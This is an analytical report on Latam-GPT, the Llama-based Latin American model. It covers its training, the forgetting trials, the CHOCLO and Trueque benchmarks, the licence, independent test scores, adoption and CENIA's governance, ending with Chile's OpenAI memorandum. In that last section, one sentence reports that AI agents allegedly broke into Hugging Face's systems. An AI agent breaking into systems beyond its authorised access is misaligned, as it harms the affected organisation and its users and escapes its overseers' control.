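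Judging by a Japanese project, Latam-GPT's training on 300 billion tokens should have taken about 15 days on 256 GPUs or a month on 128. According to ZenML's *Training a 70B Japanese Large Language Model with Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025), the Institute of Science Tokyo continued the pretraining of Llama 3.3 70B on 314 billion tokens in 16 days, using 256 H100s, which have the same peak speed as H200s.

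UCSP says the project's cluster has 256 H200s, so the best guess for the length of the final run is about two weeks, not counting failures and restarts.

The training run on 300 billion tokens probably took place between autumn 2025 and March 2026. ECLAC reported in autumn 2025 that the team had completed a first round of training and was still aiming for 300 billion tokens in version 1.0. By March 2026, *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* described Latam-GPT as a Llama model trained on that many tokens.

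### Catastrophic forgetting

In one of the team's trials, continued pretraining cut the model's score on the MMLU exam from 73 to 63 per cent. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 per cent, and the model lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing.

Forgetting happens because a language model uses the same parameters for different subjects, such as physics and law. When training adjusts those parameters to predict court rulings better, the model's answers to physics questions also change, and if the new text contains little physics, nothing corrects the change.

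The team's starting score is six points below the 79.3 per cent that vgaraujov gives as the MMLU score of the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. The team may have set up the test differently or run the trial on a smaller model, which would be much cheaper. If it used a smaller model, the full model's score might not drop by the same amount.

#### Lower learning rates

Florez compared runs at learning rates of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. The highest is close to the peak rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ that Florez gives for Meta's original training. A lower rate helps the model keep what it already knows but makes new material about Latin America harder to learn.

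It's unclear what rate the team settled on. Florez's plan for the full run marks rates of 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, lower than any in the trials, but another slide recommends a "high initial" rate.

#### Replaying science

In the runs at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, the team also used replay, mixing in text similar to the original training data to help the model keep its earlier abilities. The replay text covered science, technology, engineering and mathematics. This choice makes sense because the corpus was drawn from libraries, congresses and courts, and presumably contains plenty of history and law but less mathematics.

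The trials can't show how much replay helped on its own. The team changed both the learning rate and the text between the run at 10⁻⁴ and the other two, so either could explain a difference in scores. A run at 10⁻⁵ without replay would have separated their effects. The team may have done one, but Florez doesn't show it.

Other projects suggest that replay is worth including. *Latxa* (2024), a paper on a family of Basque models built from Llama 2, describes adding 500,000 English documents, or 0.9 billion tokens, to limit forgetting. The models' peak learning rate was 10⁻⁴, equal to the highest in the Latam-GPT trials, but they trained on only 10 billion tokens. *Continued Pretraining*, a guide from the chip maker AMD, describes Poro 2, a Finnish model that is a closer comparison because, like Latam-GPT, it was built on Llama 3.1. Poro 2 became much better at Finnish while keeping solid English.

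Both of those projects aimed mainly to add a language. Llama already handled Spanish and Portuguese fairly well, so continued pretraining was likely to improve Latam-GPT less than it had improved those models, but could harm it just as much.

Replay also has drawbacks. Meta has not released Llama's training text, so the CENIA team could only approximate it, and with the total fixed at 300 billion tokens, every science passage leaves less room for regional text. The team has not published the share of replayed text in the final corpus. It may have wanted its filtered Spanish web collection for replay, since the filter favours educational text.

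The remedies may not have been enough. The released model does worse than Meta's Instruct version of Llama on most general tests, and vgaraujov considers forgetting the most likely cause. Proving this would require the version from just before fine-tuning, which CENIA has not released.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the least documented stage. The model card doesn't give the number of examples or identify who wrote them. This matters for a regional model because the examples determine much of its conversational style, including its tone and whether it uses *tú*, *vos* or *usted*. If the team translated existing English examples, the model could give well-informed answers about Latin America and still sound like a translated American assistant.

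Florez's plan also included direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which developers train the model on pairs of answers to the same request, adjusting its parameters to make the answer marked as better more likely. Developers often use DPO to make a model more helpful or to discourage harmful replies. The released version does not seem to have gone through this stage, because the model card lists only continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the file name ends in "SFT-1.0". Judgements from people across the region would be an obvious source of pairs for a later version.

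### CHOCLO

CENIA needed new tests because a general exam such as MMLU can show what knowledge the model has lost but contains few questions about Latin America. It made two, the larger of which is CHOCLO, named after the Andean word for maize. Besides Mendoza, Andrés Carvallo, one of CENIA's five centre researchers, seems to have helped make it, since vgaraujov's first version credits him with the datasets.

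The team built CHOCLO from Wikidata, a free database that records facts as links between entities. For example, one entry links Gabriela Mistral to the town of Vicuña by the relation "place of birth". A program can turn this into the question "Where was Gabriela Mistral born?" with "Vicuña" as the answer. The team selected popular entities connected with Latin America, assembled them into a network of facts and generated questions from it. The questions cover subjects including food, plants and animals, geography, traditions and public figures, at three levels of difficulty.

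Mendoza gave ECLAC a somewhat different account in 2025, saying that researchers started from reliable passages of text rather than a database. Both accounts can be true if the team used Wikidata to choose the subjects and texts to supply or check the answers. They may also describe different stages of the work.

The public test version of CHOCLO has 104,847 questions, and vgaraujov ran all of them. Florez's slides give "200K questions and answers" for the same dataset. The simplest explanation is that the larger figure includes both questions and answers, which would total 209,694. The team may also have removed about half of an earlier set before release.

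CHOCLO is not a good test of the project's main argument about data. Florez argued that partners hold text that other companies' models have never been trained on, but CHOCLO's questions come from Wikidata, which anyone can download. Wikidata's popular entities tend to have Wikipedia articles too. vgaraujov says Latam-GPT beats newer rival models on CHOCLO because the facts "were simply never in their training data". That is doubtful for facts in a public database. More likely, many of them appeared in that data too rarely for the models to learn them.

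That would still be a real gap, and other evidence suggests there is one. *Leveraging Wikidata* tested models on a separate set of questions about Latin America and a comparable set about Spain, all in Spanish. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 81.5 per cent on Latin America and 88.0 on Spain. The French model Mistral-large scored 85.4 and 87.6.

Latam-GPT's training text may also have included some of the test material. The same project made both the benchmark and the training text, which included questions with answers in its second phase. The team may have removed any overlap, and could document this in the promised technical report.

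### Trueque and Copuchat

The public helped to make Trueque ("barter"), a test that the team built from six months of questions and answers on the chat site Copuchat, named after Chilean slang for gossip. Florez says cleaning and filtering left 2,000 pairs, but the public beta contains only 500, which people have reviewed. The other 1,500 may be waiting for review, or the team may be holding them back so that developers can't train on them.

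Trueque covers things that a database of facts would miss, because users ask about whatever interests them in their own words, but it is small. For a model that scores around 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points with 500 questions, 2.2 with 2,000 and 0.3 with the whole of CHOCLO. A gap of two or three points between models on the beta therefore means little.

Partner institutions were less visibly involved in the tests than the public was. Mendoza told ECLAC that the team drew on texts from different countries and cultures, some of which may have come from partners, but no account of either benchmark identifies an institution that wrote or checked questions. The project also has not published how many Copuchat users came from each country. Copuchat, a site with a Chilean name run by a Chilean centre, probably attracted more Chileans than Hondurans or Paraguayans.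 Unless the team corrected for that, knowledge of Chile will count for more on Trueque than knowledge of the region as a whole.

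## What was released in June 2026 and how it performs

Latam-GPT and its two tests are public, but the training corpus and the technical report appear to be unpublished six months after the release. In Lima, Florez had listed open-source code, the training dataset and the benchmarks among the project's features. The table compares those plans with what the team has published. It draws mainly on the project's Hugging Face page, LatamGPT, and on the model card, which the user StudioRose95 has reposted with a copy of the model.

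| Item | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of Latam-GPT | 29 May 2026, updated 8 June | Public |
| Model card | June 2026 | Public |
| Wayra, the small text-filtering model | About August 2025, updated 28 May 2026 | Public |
| CHOCLO | By early May 2026 | Public |
| Trueque | By June 2026 | Beta with 500 questions |
| Filtered Spanish web text | By December 2024 | Public |
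| Training code | In Florez's plans | No link in the model card |
| LatamGPT Corpus 1.0 | "Soon" in June 2026 | No sign of it |
| Data catalogue and technical report | "Soon" in June 2026 | No sign of them |

Nobody outside the project could download Latam-GPT's weights until the end of May, but some reports made the release sound earlier and more complete than it was. In April, Convergencia Latina's *How Latam-GPT was built, the LLM made by and for Latin America* (2026) described a base of code, data and files that had come out in February.

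Wayra is useful even to people who never run Latam-GPT. Measuring the perplexity of billions of web pages with a large model takes a lot of computing power, so the team trained a 55-million-parameter model to reproduce the scores of a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. According to *WayraPPL*, a research paper on the method, the smaller model is about 10.5 times as fast and ranks texts in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). It handles Spanish, Portuguese and English.

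The corpus may be more valuable than anything the team has released so far. Vladimir Araujo, the language-model researcher behind the site vgaraujov, argues that newer models soon overtake any set of weights, while regional data can improve every later model. Developers cannot yet fine-tune a newer model on the corpus or use it for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant passages and gives them to a model along with the user's question.

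### What the Llama licence allows

Anyone who uses Latam-GPT must accept the Llama 3.1 Community License. Meta reproduces it in full on *Llama 3.1 8B*, its page for the smallest model in the family. The licence is generous in most respects. A university or company may copy, change and redistribute the model without paying Meta, and may build commercial products on it. The user owns its changes, while Meta keeps its rights in Llama.

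A partner that distributes its own version has four main duties:

- Include the licence and a notice of Meta's copyright.
- Display "Built with Llama" prominently, for example on a website or in the documentation.
- Start the new model's name with "Llama".
- Follow Meta's acceptable use policy.

The naming rule presumably explains why the released file is called Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0, although officials just call the model Latam-GPT. The rule also covers models that developers train on Llama's outputs. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a line-by-line comparison, shows that Meta dropped its previous licence's ban on using those outputs to improve other companies' language models. A partner can therefore have Latam-GPT write practice questions and use them to train a smaller model from another company. If the partner publishes that model, its name must start with "Llama".

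The best-known restriction hardly matters here. Companies need separate permission from Meta if they had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, so a Latin American company that passes that number later is unaffected.

The clause on lawsuits could matter more to a coalition of libraries and universities. An institution that files a lawsuit claiming Llama infringes its copyright loses its licence that day. A university press that found its books in Meta's training data would have to choose between suing and using Latam-GPT, even if it had donated text to the project. Users must also compensate Meta for third-party claims over their use of the model. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks its terms, and they must then delete the model. California courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes.

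The use policy prohibits using the model for military purposes, to operate critical infrastructure, or to practise medicine or law without a licence. Users who process health data must obtain any consent that local law requires. These terms do not rule out the hospital logistics that Soto suggested, but a public health service would need legal advice before it entered patient records into the model.

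These restrictions make "open source" the wrong term. The standard definition, from the Open Source Initiative, doesn't allow limits on who may use a program or for what purpose, and Meta's licence limits both. *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT* (Linna, 2026), published in October on the European Commission's portal for open-source software, still uses the term. CENIA could still release the corpus and training code on freer terms because neither came from Meta, but it would need the data partners' agreement for their text.

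### The claim that it was made entirely in Latin America

On Hugging Face, the project calls Latam-GPT the "first foundation model created completely within Latin America". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others adapt, and Latam-GPT is itself adapted from one made by Meta. Meta did about 98 per cent of the pretraining behind the released model, because the regional corpus is about 2 per cent of the size of Meta's and each token takes the same amount of arithmetic in both stages. Meta's stage took 7.0 million GPU-hours.

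The claim probably fails for CENIA's part as well, since the main training run most likely used Amazon servers in the United States.

The word "first" is also doubtful, because Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company, had already trained Meta's original Llama further on Portuguese text in 2023. The evidence does support the claim that a mainly Chilean team chose the text, planned the extra training, fine-tuned the model and built new tests for it. That is a substantial achievement for a publicly backed project in the region.

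### The memory barrier

Latam-GPT's weights take up 140 gigabytes, which nearly fills an H200 GPU. A gaming graphics card usually has 8 to 32 gigabytes. Given the design of Llama 3.1 70B, each token of a conversation needs about a third of a megabyte more, so a text of 32,768 tokens adds roughly 11 gigabytes and makes a second H200 necessary. At $4 per GPU-hour, running two H200s around the clock would cost about $5,800 a month, or $70,000 a year.

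Users can reduce the memory Latam-GPT needs by storing each parameter less precisely. At one byte per parameter instead of two, the weights shrink to 70 gigabytes and fit on one large GPU. Featherless AI hosts a one-byte version, so developers can pay for access without owning the hardware. At half a byte, the weights take up 35 gigabytes, which fits on a powerful workstation. Compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and no published test measures how much accuracy Latam-GPT loses.

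Featherless AI says the model can handle up to 32,768 tokens of text at once, about 64 pages by García's measure. Meta gives a limit of 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.1. The lower figure may be the host's own setting, but anyone planning to summarise long court files would need to check the limit first.

A much smaller model with a similar name appeared in July. Featherless' *latamgpt 1b sft* (2026) describes a model with a billion parameters, which would need about 2 gigabytes and could run on an ordinary laptop. The model comes from the personal account "manucif", which probably belongs to Manuel Cifuentes, a member of the project's Hugging Face group. Its maker fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 1B rather than compressing Latam-GPT. The fine-tuning used instructions that included Ibero-American questions and Chilean conversations, apparently without the long training on the regional corpus.

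### Araujo's tests

CENIA released the weights without any scores, so Araujo tested the model. Araujo works outside the project but wrote a 2021 paper with Álvaro Soto and Marcelo Mendoza, who later led Latam-GPT and its benchmarks.

Araujo gave the same questions in Spanish to Latam-GPT and three other instruction-following models: Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. The last two are about two years newer than Llama 3.1 and less than half its size. For CHOCLO and Trueque, an OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-mini, judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. The scores are percentages, except for EQ-Bench, which has its own 0-to-100 scale.

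| Test | Questions | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-ProX, academic subjects | 11,759 | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM, school mathematics | 250 | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench, emotional reasoning | 168 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| HeadQA, medical exams | 2,742 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 21.0 | 52.0 |
| CHOCLO, regional knowledge | 104,847 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
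| Trueque, regional questions from users | 500 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |

Gemma's score on HeadQA is almost certainly due to a fault in the test setup. Araujo ran the test three times and got about 21 each time, which is worse than guessing.

#### General ability

Latam-GPT is clearly weaker than Meta's Llama Instruct model on academic subjects and mathematics. It solved 197 problems on the mathematics test and Llama solved 222, a bigger difference than chance would normally produce, even on a test this small. The two are level on HeadQA. Latam-GPT trails Gemma and Qwen by more than 30 points on academic subjects.

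The cause of the loss is much harder to determine. The first version of Araujo's report said CENIA started from the Llama model in the table, but the revised version corrects this. That model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, is Meta's own fine-tuned version of the base that CENIA used. Latam-GPT could therefore be behind because continued pretraining erased some of what the base had learned or because Meta did the fine-tuning better.

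Araujo's argument that forgetting occurred rests on the older MMLU exam. Meta's fine-tuning raised Llama's score on that exam from 79.3 to 83.6, so CENIA's fine-tuning should also have helped a little. Latam-GPT's deficit of nearly 16 points suggests that the damage came before fine-tuning.

MMLU is a poor guide here, though, because MMLU-ProX is a translated version of a harder exam, MMLU-Pro. On that exam, Meta reports 53.8 for the base model and 66.4 for Instruct, so its fine-tuning raised the score by 12.6 points. If CENIA's fine-tuning had added nothing on such questions, forgetting would have to explain only about 3 of the 16 points. That assumption is extreme, and Meta's scores are for English, so forgetting may well have done more harm. The team saw forgetting in its own trials, but Araujo's results cannot show how many of the 16 points it explains.

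The HeadQA result is another hint that fine-tuning played a part. The testing software normally scores HeadQA by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Latam-GPT matched Llama on HeadQA but fell behind on the three tests that require a written answer, where a correct answer in the wrong format can lose marks. The difference in subject could also explain these results, since medical exams depend heavily on memorised facts. A simple next step would be to run Meta's public base model on the same Spanish tests.

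#### Regional knowledge

Latam-GPT came first on CHOCLO, 1.9 points ahead of Llama. The test has more than 100,000 questions, so the lead is very unlikely to be luck, but it is small, at about 2,000 extra correct answers.

Most of Latam-GPT's larger leads over Gemma (8.2 points) and Qwen (12.4) probably come from the Llama model it was built on, not from CENIA's work. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which was not trained on the regional corpus, already beats Gemma by 6.3 points and Qwen by 10.5. It has more than twice as many parameters as either model, and larger models generally retain more rare facts. Araujo, however, takes the leads as evidence that regional knowledge doesn't come simply from a model being large or new.

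Latam-GPT scored 2.7 points higher than Llama on easy questions, 1.6 higher on intermediate ones and 1.3 higher on hard ones, an improvement of about 5 per cent over Llama's score at every level. These results are also less encouraging than Florez's argument about rare words would suggest, because the gain should be largest on the hard questions if the corpus mainly taught the model obscure facts.

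Trueque gives a different ranking. Latam-GPT answered 13 more of the 500 questions correctly than Llama, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemma answered 64 more correctly than Latam-GPT, far too many for chance to explain. Trueque is small, but it is probably closer to ordinary use than CHOCLO. On this evidence, Gemma looks like the better choice for a company building a chat service today, and it needs less than half the memory.

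Araujo ran nearly every test only once and switched off extended reasoning in Gemma and Qwen, which may have lowered their scores. None of the tests was in Portuguese, so how well Latam-GPT performs for Brazil, the region's largest country, remains unknown.

### Other scores

The results table in the March 2026 bias study, *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, has a blank row for Latam-GPT, with a note that results from the official release will follow. The researchers, two of whom have CENIA affiliations, also thank the Latam-GPT team for sharing its model's results, so unpublished scores may exist.

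Regional specialisation does not guarantee a higher score. In the same table, PatagonIA, which specialises in Chilean Spanish, scored 82.0 per cent on the questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America, below the 83.9 per cent scored by Mistral-medium, a general French model. When Latam-GPT's score appears, readers will need to compare it with a score for Llama 3.1 70B to see what CENIA's training added. The only Llama model the study has tested so far is the 8-billion-parameter version, which scored 69.2 per cent.

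CENIA does not appear to have published any official scores since June. The closest substitute is a chart in Florez's slides that compares models of 20 billion to a trillion parameters on a "Latam-GPT Benchmark", but the chart has no explanation of how the team ran the test.

### Who uses it

There is good evidence that people have downloaded and tried Latam-GPT, but very little evidence that any institution relies on it. In July 2026 the LatamGPT page on Hugging Face showed 891 downloads for the model and about 1,980 for Wayra, and these counts normally cover the past month. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one laboratory may download a model many times and one hosting company may serve hundreds of users from a single copy.

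At least one developer reported that the model, when called from another program, got stuck repeating a word that should only mark the start of its own turn. The developer's or the host's settings may be the cause, since changing the standard conversation format can stop answers from ending properly, according to the model card. A member of the project's group was active in the discussion in June, but the team had not updated the weights again by mid-July.

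#### The UNESCO agreement

The most prominent planned use of Latam-GPT is in education. Esther Kuisch Laroche, who directs UNESCO's Santiago office, and Mónica Soto Pérez, CENIA's chief operating officer, signed an agreement between their organisations at the end of February 2026. In the announcement, published by AI Spectrum India, the two organisations list making Latam-GPT available to education ministries among their first milestones and call the model "a key tool" of UNESCO's new regional observatory on AI in education.

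The public could not yet download the model, so the milestone was a promise. UNESCO launched the observatory in Santiago on 14 April (Digital Watch, *UNESCO launches regional observatory on AI in education*, 2026), more than six weeks before the weights were released. The ministries or the observatory may have had private access, but the announcement names no ministry, and there is no public evidence that either a ministry or the observatory has used the model.

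The model card advises against using Latam-GPT in education, health, finance or justice without additional controls. A ministry would need to test the model on its own tasks, filter the model's answers and have people check important ones. The agreement covers training for teachers and technical teams, which could help, but the announcement gives no budget for computing or building an application.

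#### Other plans and trials

The Chilean municipalities that tried an early version do not seem to have published any results. There is also no published evidence that Digevo's planned customer-service programs are running on Latam-GPT.

These projects have to compete with tools people already use. According to a Microsoft report cited by TeleSemana, 24 per cent of working-age Chileans and 25.9 per cent of Colombians used AI in the second quarter of 2026. CENIA and Microsoft plan case studies that could provide the first detailed account of the model in regular use.

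## Who governs the project

CENIA makes most of the known decisions about Latam-GPT. Its board and the authorities it answers to are Chilean. There is no sign that partner institutions in other countries have a vote on the model they helped build.

### CENIA's board and advisers

Like other non-profit corporations in Chile, CENIA has a board. In its annual report for 2024, CENIA lists seven members:

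- four representatives of the founding universities, one for each
- one representative of Chilean industry
- one representative of CENIA's principal investigators
- CENIA's director

The founding universities hold a majority of the board's seats, though it is unclear how the board votes. Neither the Chilean government nor CAF has a seat. If all four founders are Chilean, as seems likely, no foreign institution has one either.

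The board meets twice a year to review the centre's progress, its strategy for the next period and its budget. That is too rarely to run a project like Latam-GPT. On that schedule, it would have met once or twice between the launch in February 2026 and the Microsoft memorandum in October, so the director and staff must have made most of the decisions.

In 2024 CENIA's staff worked in four units: research, technology transfer, public engagement and operations. The engagement unit forms alliances with other institutions, and operations handles the money. A scientific committee, with one member from each of CENIA's five lines of research, evaluates researchers, checks that research budgets are transparent and has led the centre's work on research ethics. The annual report's chapter on governance doesn't list reviewing Latam-GPT among the committee's duties, though the committee could be a natural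 place to do it.

An international advisory committee meets once a year, in December, to hear about CENIA's main achievements and give feedback. Its five members in the 2024 report were Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University, Tania Bedrax-Weiss of Google, Jaime Moreno of IBM, Bárbara Poblete of Amazon, and René Vidal of the University of Pennsylvania and Amazon. Going by these affiliations, all five worked for US universities or companies.

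Two of the five committee members, Poblete and Vidal, had ties to Amazon, which supplied the computers for the first version of Latam-GPT. Those ties would be a conflict of interest if the committee advised CENIA on which cloud to use, but there is no evidence that it did, and its role is only advisory. CENIA has since moved the model to Microsoft's cloud, which suggests that Amazon had no lasting influence over the choice. Still, Poblete and Vidal should sit out any discussion of cloud suppliers, and it is unclear whether CENIA has a rule requiring this.

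### Who checks CENIA

The board answers to Chile's Justice Ministry and to the tax authority. CENIA also sends the research agency ANID quarterly financial reports and indicators of its performance as a research centre. It works with external auditors as well.

These checks cover money, taxes and scientific output. If CENIA misspent a grant, ANID or an auditor should notice. But none of these bodies is responsible for checking whether a library in Bogotá agreed to have its text reused, or whether the model handles Paraguay as well as it handles Chile. A partner with such a complaint would have to rely on its own contract with CENIA.

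### No known charter

We found no charter, steering committee or voting rule for the Latam-GPT coalition, nor the text of any partner agreement. CENIA's chapter on governance names no separate body for the project. Such documents may still exist, since CENIA has signed contracts with dozens of institutions.

Agreements between governments could also include terms on how the project is governed. Chile signed one with Brazil in April 2025 and made another with Costa Rica that December, according to BNamericas' *Chile, Costa Rica seal AI agreement to strengthen Latam-GPT project* (2025). It is unclear whether either agreement gives the other country a say in the model or only promises cooperation.

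Two days after the launch, Access Partnership listed what outsiders still needed to know about Latam-GPT. The June release settled two of those points, the licence and whether people could download the weights. The governance questions remain open: who is responsible for maintenance, how the project decides on updates, and how it will pay for them.

### Five decisions

The table lists who is known to make five of the main decisions and what part institutions outside Chile play in each. Where an entry is "None known", a private arrangement could still exist.

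| Decision | Who makes it | Role of institutions outside Chile |
|---|---|---|
| How to use the data | CENIA's data and ethics teams, within each contract | Each can refuse to supply its own text; Datysoc advises |
| How to spend the money | CENIA's management, with a review by its board | None known, though CAF may have set conditions |
| Which computers to use | CENIA, within the limits of donated credits | Amazon and Microsoft decide what to give; Microsoft also helps with planning |
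| The licence | Meta for the weights, CENIA for its own data and code | Data partners may need to agree before CENIA releases their text |
| The next version | CENIA, whose new director has announced one | None known |

#### Data

A partner has the most control before it signs, when it can refuse to hand over its own text, though it can't stop CENIA from using anyone else's. After the partner signs, CENIA checks its own compliance with the contract, and partners can't easily verify that compliance without a published data catalogue.

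Some people outside Chile, such as Patricia Díaz of Datysoc and Freddy Vilches, influence the project through their work. Their advice may well affect CENIA's decisions, but there is no evidence that CENIA has to follow it.

#### Spending and computing

CENIA's board reviews the centre's budget and spending. CAF could have influence that other foreign partners lack, because development banks normally attach conditions to their money. Most of CAF's owners are Latin American and Caribbean governments, so such conditions would be the nearest thing to a regional check on spending. The terms of CAF's support for Latam-GPT do not appear to be public.

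The cloud companies have a more visible role. Amazon and Microsoft decided how much computing to donate, and TeleSemana reported that Microsoft's AI for Good Lab will help draw up the technical plan. No university or library outside Chile has a comparable role on record, although several dozen institutions supplied the material that makes the model regional. The difference probably has more to do with expertise and timing than with any wish to exclude them. Still, a supplier has an interest in a plan that uses its services, so CENIA would be wise to have someone else review it.

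If later versions move to Arica, CENIA will have to share the decision with the University of Tarapacá. Rivero writes that the university itself invested the $10 million in the computing centre. That would give it a strong claim to decide who uses the machine and when.

#### The licence

Neither CENIA nor its partners can change Meta's licence terms for the current weights, which they accepted, in effect, when the team chose Llama as the base model. CENIA can choose a model with a freer licence next time, so choosing the base model is also the main decision about the licence. No partner outside the technical team is known to have taken part in choosing Llama.

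Data partners may have real power over the release of the training corpus, because CENIA may need their agreement to publish their text.

#### The next version

For a new version, the team will have to choose a base model and decide whether to add an Indigenous language and how much of the text should come from smaller countries. Partners could reasonably disagree on these choices. CENIA's board reviews strategy, so it would presumably see the plan, but it is unclear whether the partners would.

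#### Going their own way

Because Latam-GPT's weights are open, partners can adapt the model without a vote or CENIA's permission. Brookings describes the design as federated, with a shared base that each country can adapt to its own needs, such as handling Argentine legal documents, Colombian health records or Mexican school curricula.

But the ministry can't repeat the regional training on a newer and better base model without the corpus, and only CENIA is known to hold all of it. Publishing the corpus would give partners more power over the project as well as more information about it, because a group that disliked CENIA's choices could build its own version.

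### The new government

José Antonio Kast succeeded Boric as president in March 2026, a month after Latam-GPT's launch. The project has continued under Kast so far. CENIA released the weights in the new government's third month and signed the Microsoft memorandum in its eighth.

CENIA's structure probably helped, because the government has no seat on the board and so a new minister can't replace the centre's leaders by changing a few appointments. The government can still put pressure on CENIA through its core funding, which comes from ANID, part of the science ministry. It is unclear whether that funding has changed under Kast.

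The ministry has been unstable. Its undersecretary, Rafael Araos, left in May after disagreements with the new minister, Ximena Lincolao. His successor, Carolina Rossi, resigned on 19 November after a dispute over the dismissal of officials, according to CNN Chile's *Chile quiere jugar en las grandes ligas de la innovación global* (2026). The government's spokesman, Gonzalo Arenas, admitted that the ministry had not worked as expected, GDA reported. None of this concerns Latam-GPT directly, but it could slow the project, because a ministry that keeps losing senior officials may take longer to approve funding or agree to use the model.

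### The new director

Soto was still CENIA's director when Rivero wrote about the project on 2 March 2026. By 30 October Pablo Barceló had taken over, according to *Los planes del nuevo director del Cenia* (Zecchetto, 2026) in the business newspaper Diario Financiero. It is unclear how CENIA chose Barceló or exactly when. The change of director and the change of government are connected only by having happened in the same year.

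Barceló already worked at CENIA, which makes a sudden break with Soto's plans less likely. CENIA's 2024 report lists Barceló as one of two principal investigators in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. But Soto also coordinated Latam-GPT personally, and it is unclear whether Barceló has taken over that job. Much of the coalition grew out of personal contacts, which a new coordinator would need time to rebuild.

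Barceló's plans, as Zecchetto reports them, include:

- a new version of Latam-GPT
- a network of regional centres that share their AI capabilities
- GPU servers at the innovation centre of the Pontifical Catholic University in Santiago, where CENIA has its office
- a "venture studio", an organisation that creates and supports start-ups

The new version is the most important of these for the coalition and the hardest to assess. No date, base model or budget for it is public. Microsoft's current credits would not cover another full training run.

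The network could give partners outside Chile a larger role, but this depends on what "regional" means. In Chile the word can refer to the country's own regions or to Latin America. Barceló also wants CENIA to become a regional hub for AI, which suggests he means Latin America. If so, a centre in Colombia or Mexico could collect its own text, write tests for its own country and train local engineers. But partners could share skills and machines without sharing decisions, so a network with CENIA at its hub might not change who controls the project.

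The GPU servers may be the 24-GPU cluster that CENIA sought ANID funding for in 2025, since the application also placed that cluster on a Catholic University campus. A cluster of that size would be more useful for fine-tuning, testing and running the finished model than for another long training run. With its own servers, CENIA could at least keep Latam-GPT running if Microsoft did not renew its credits.

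The venture studio could help with the shortage of applications. So far CENIA has relied on other organisations to build them, with few public results. A start-up from the studio could build a tool for schools or clinics on Latam-GPT, or it could choose whichever model works best and costs least, which at present may well be a different one.

### The OpenAI agreement

Lincolao and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the three-page memorandum on public services, civil-service training and start-ups in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. GDA reported that Chile was the first Latin American country to join OpenAI's programme for governments, which ten other countries, including South Korea, Britain and Germany, had already joined.

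*OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) calls the agreement non-binding and says the details will come later. The ministry and OpenAI plan to explore using several products, including ChatGPT Edu (for education) and Codex (for programming). OpenAI representatives will attend monthly working meetings with the ministry.

#### The dispute in Chile

Most of the criticism concerned personal data. Gael Yeomans, who leads the left-wing opposition party Frente Amplio, accused Lincolao of signing the agreement behind Chile's back without clear protection for citizens' data. El Mostrador's *Acuerdo del Gobierno con OpenAI bajo la lupa* (2026) reports that the opposition also objected to a confidentiality provision and took the matter to the comptroller general, who checks the legality of government actions. The comptroller gave the ministry ten days to provide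 information.

The memorandum does not authorise OpenAI to use state databases, as Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026) pointed out. The memorandum leaves the rules on data to future contracts. In the same article, the researcher Claudia López warned that such contracts could concentrate information about citizens with one supplier. Lincolao, the minister, replied to critics in a letter to El Mercurio that adopting AI "cannot mean handing over Chileans' data", and has also said that any purchase would go through a public tender.

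Several critics have links to CENIA or to Latam-GPT's early years:

- A Claudia López, probably the same person, appears in CENIA's 2024 report as a principal investigator in human-centred AI.
- Baeza-Yates, of CENIA's advisory committee, asked whether Chile wants to depend on a company "with so little ethics".
- Aisén Etcheverry was science minister when work on Latam-GPT began. Etcheverry objected to "the nature of the company" and to Chile's lack of a technology strategy, rather than to public–private partnerships as such, in Cooperativa's *Exministra Etcheverry cuestionó acuerdo del Gobierno con OpenAI* (2026).

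These people were speaking for themselves. CENIA does not seem to have taken a public position, and it would have good reasons not to, because it depends on the ministry's agency for money and on another American company for computing.

Recent events prompted the objection to OpenAI itself. On the day of the signing, California's attorney general sued the company over alleged security failures, GDA reported, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. CENIA distributes Latam-GPT through Hugging Face, but there is no indication that the break-in affected the model.

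#### What it means for Latam-GPT

The agreement could take away some of Latam-GPT's most likely users. The memorandum mentions opportunities in education, public services and health, the same three fields as CENIA's planned case studies with Microsoft. Most officials who want to try AI next year would probably use a finished OpenAI product rather than build an application on Latam-GPT, which needs two large GPUs and people to maintain it.

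The ministry's tone has also changed. In February the previous science minister, Aldo Valle, warned against relying passively on other people's systems. In the letter to El Mercurio, Lincolao denied that the OpenAI agreement meant relying on foreign technology and wrote that the ministry was working with several partners to build Chile's own abilities. CNN Chile's account of the letter mentions OpenAI and the voice-technology company ElevenLabs as partners, but not CENIA or Latam-GPT.

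The memorandum does not mean that Chile has replaced Latam-GPT with ChatGPT. It commits the government to no purchases, and civil servants trained in one chatbot can use those skills with another model. CENIA also signed its own broad cooperation agreement with the Ministry General Secretariat of the Presidency in 2024, and that agreement can be extended to any public body. Latam-GPT is based on Meta's model and runs on Microsoft's computers, so the choice is not simply between a Chilean system and a foreign one.

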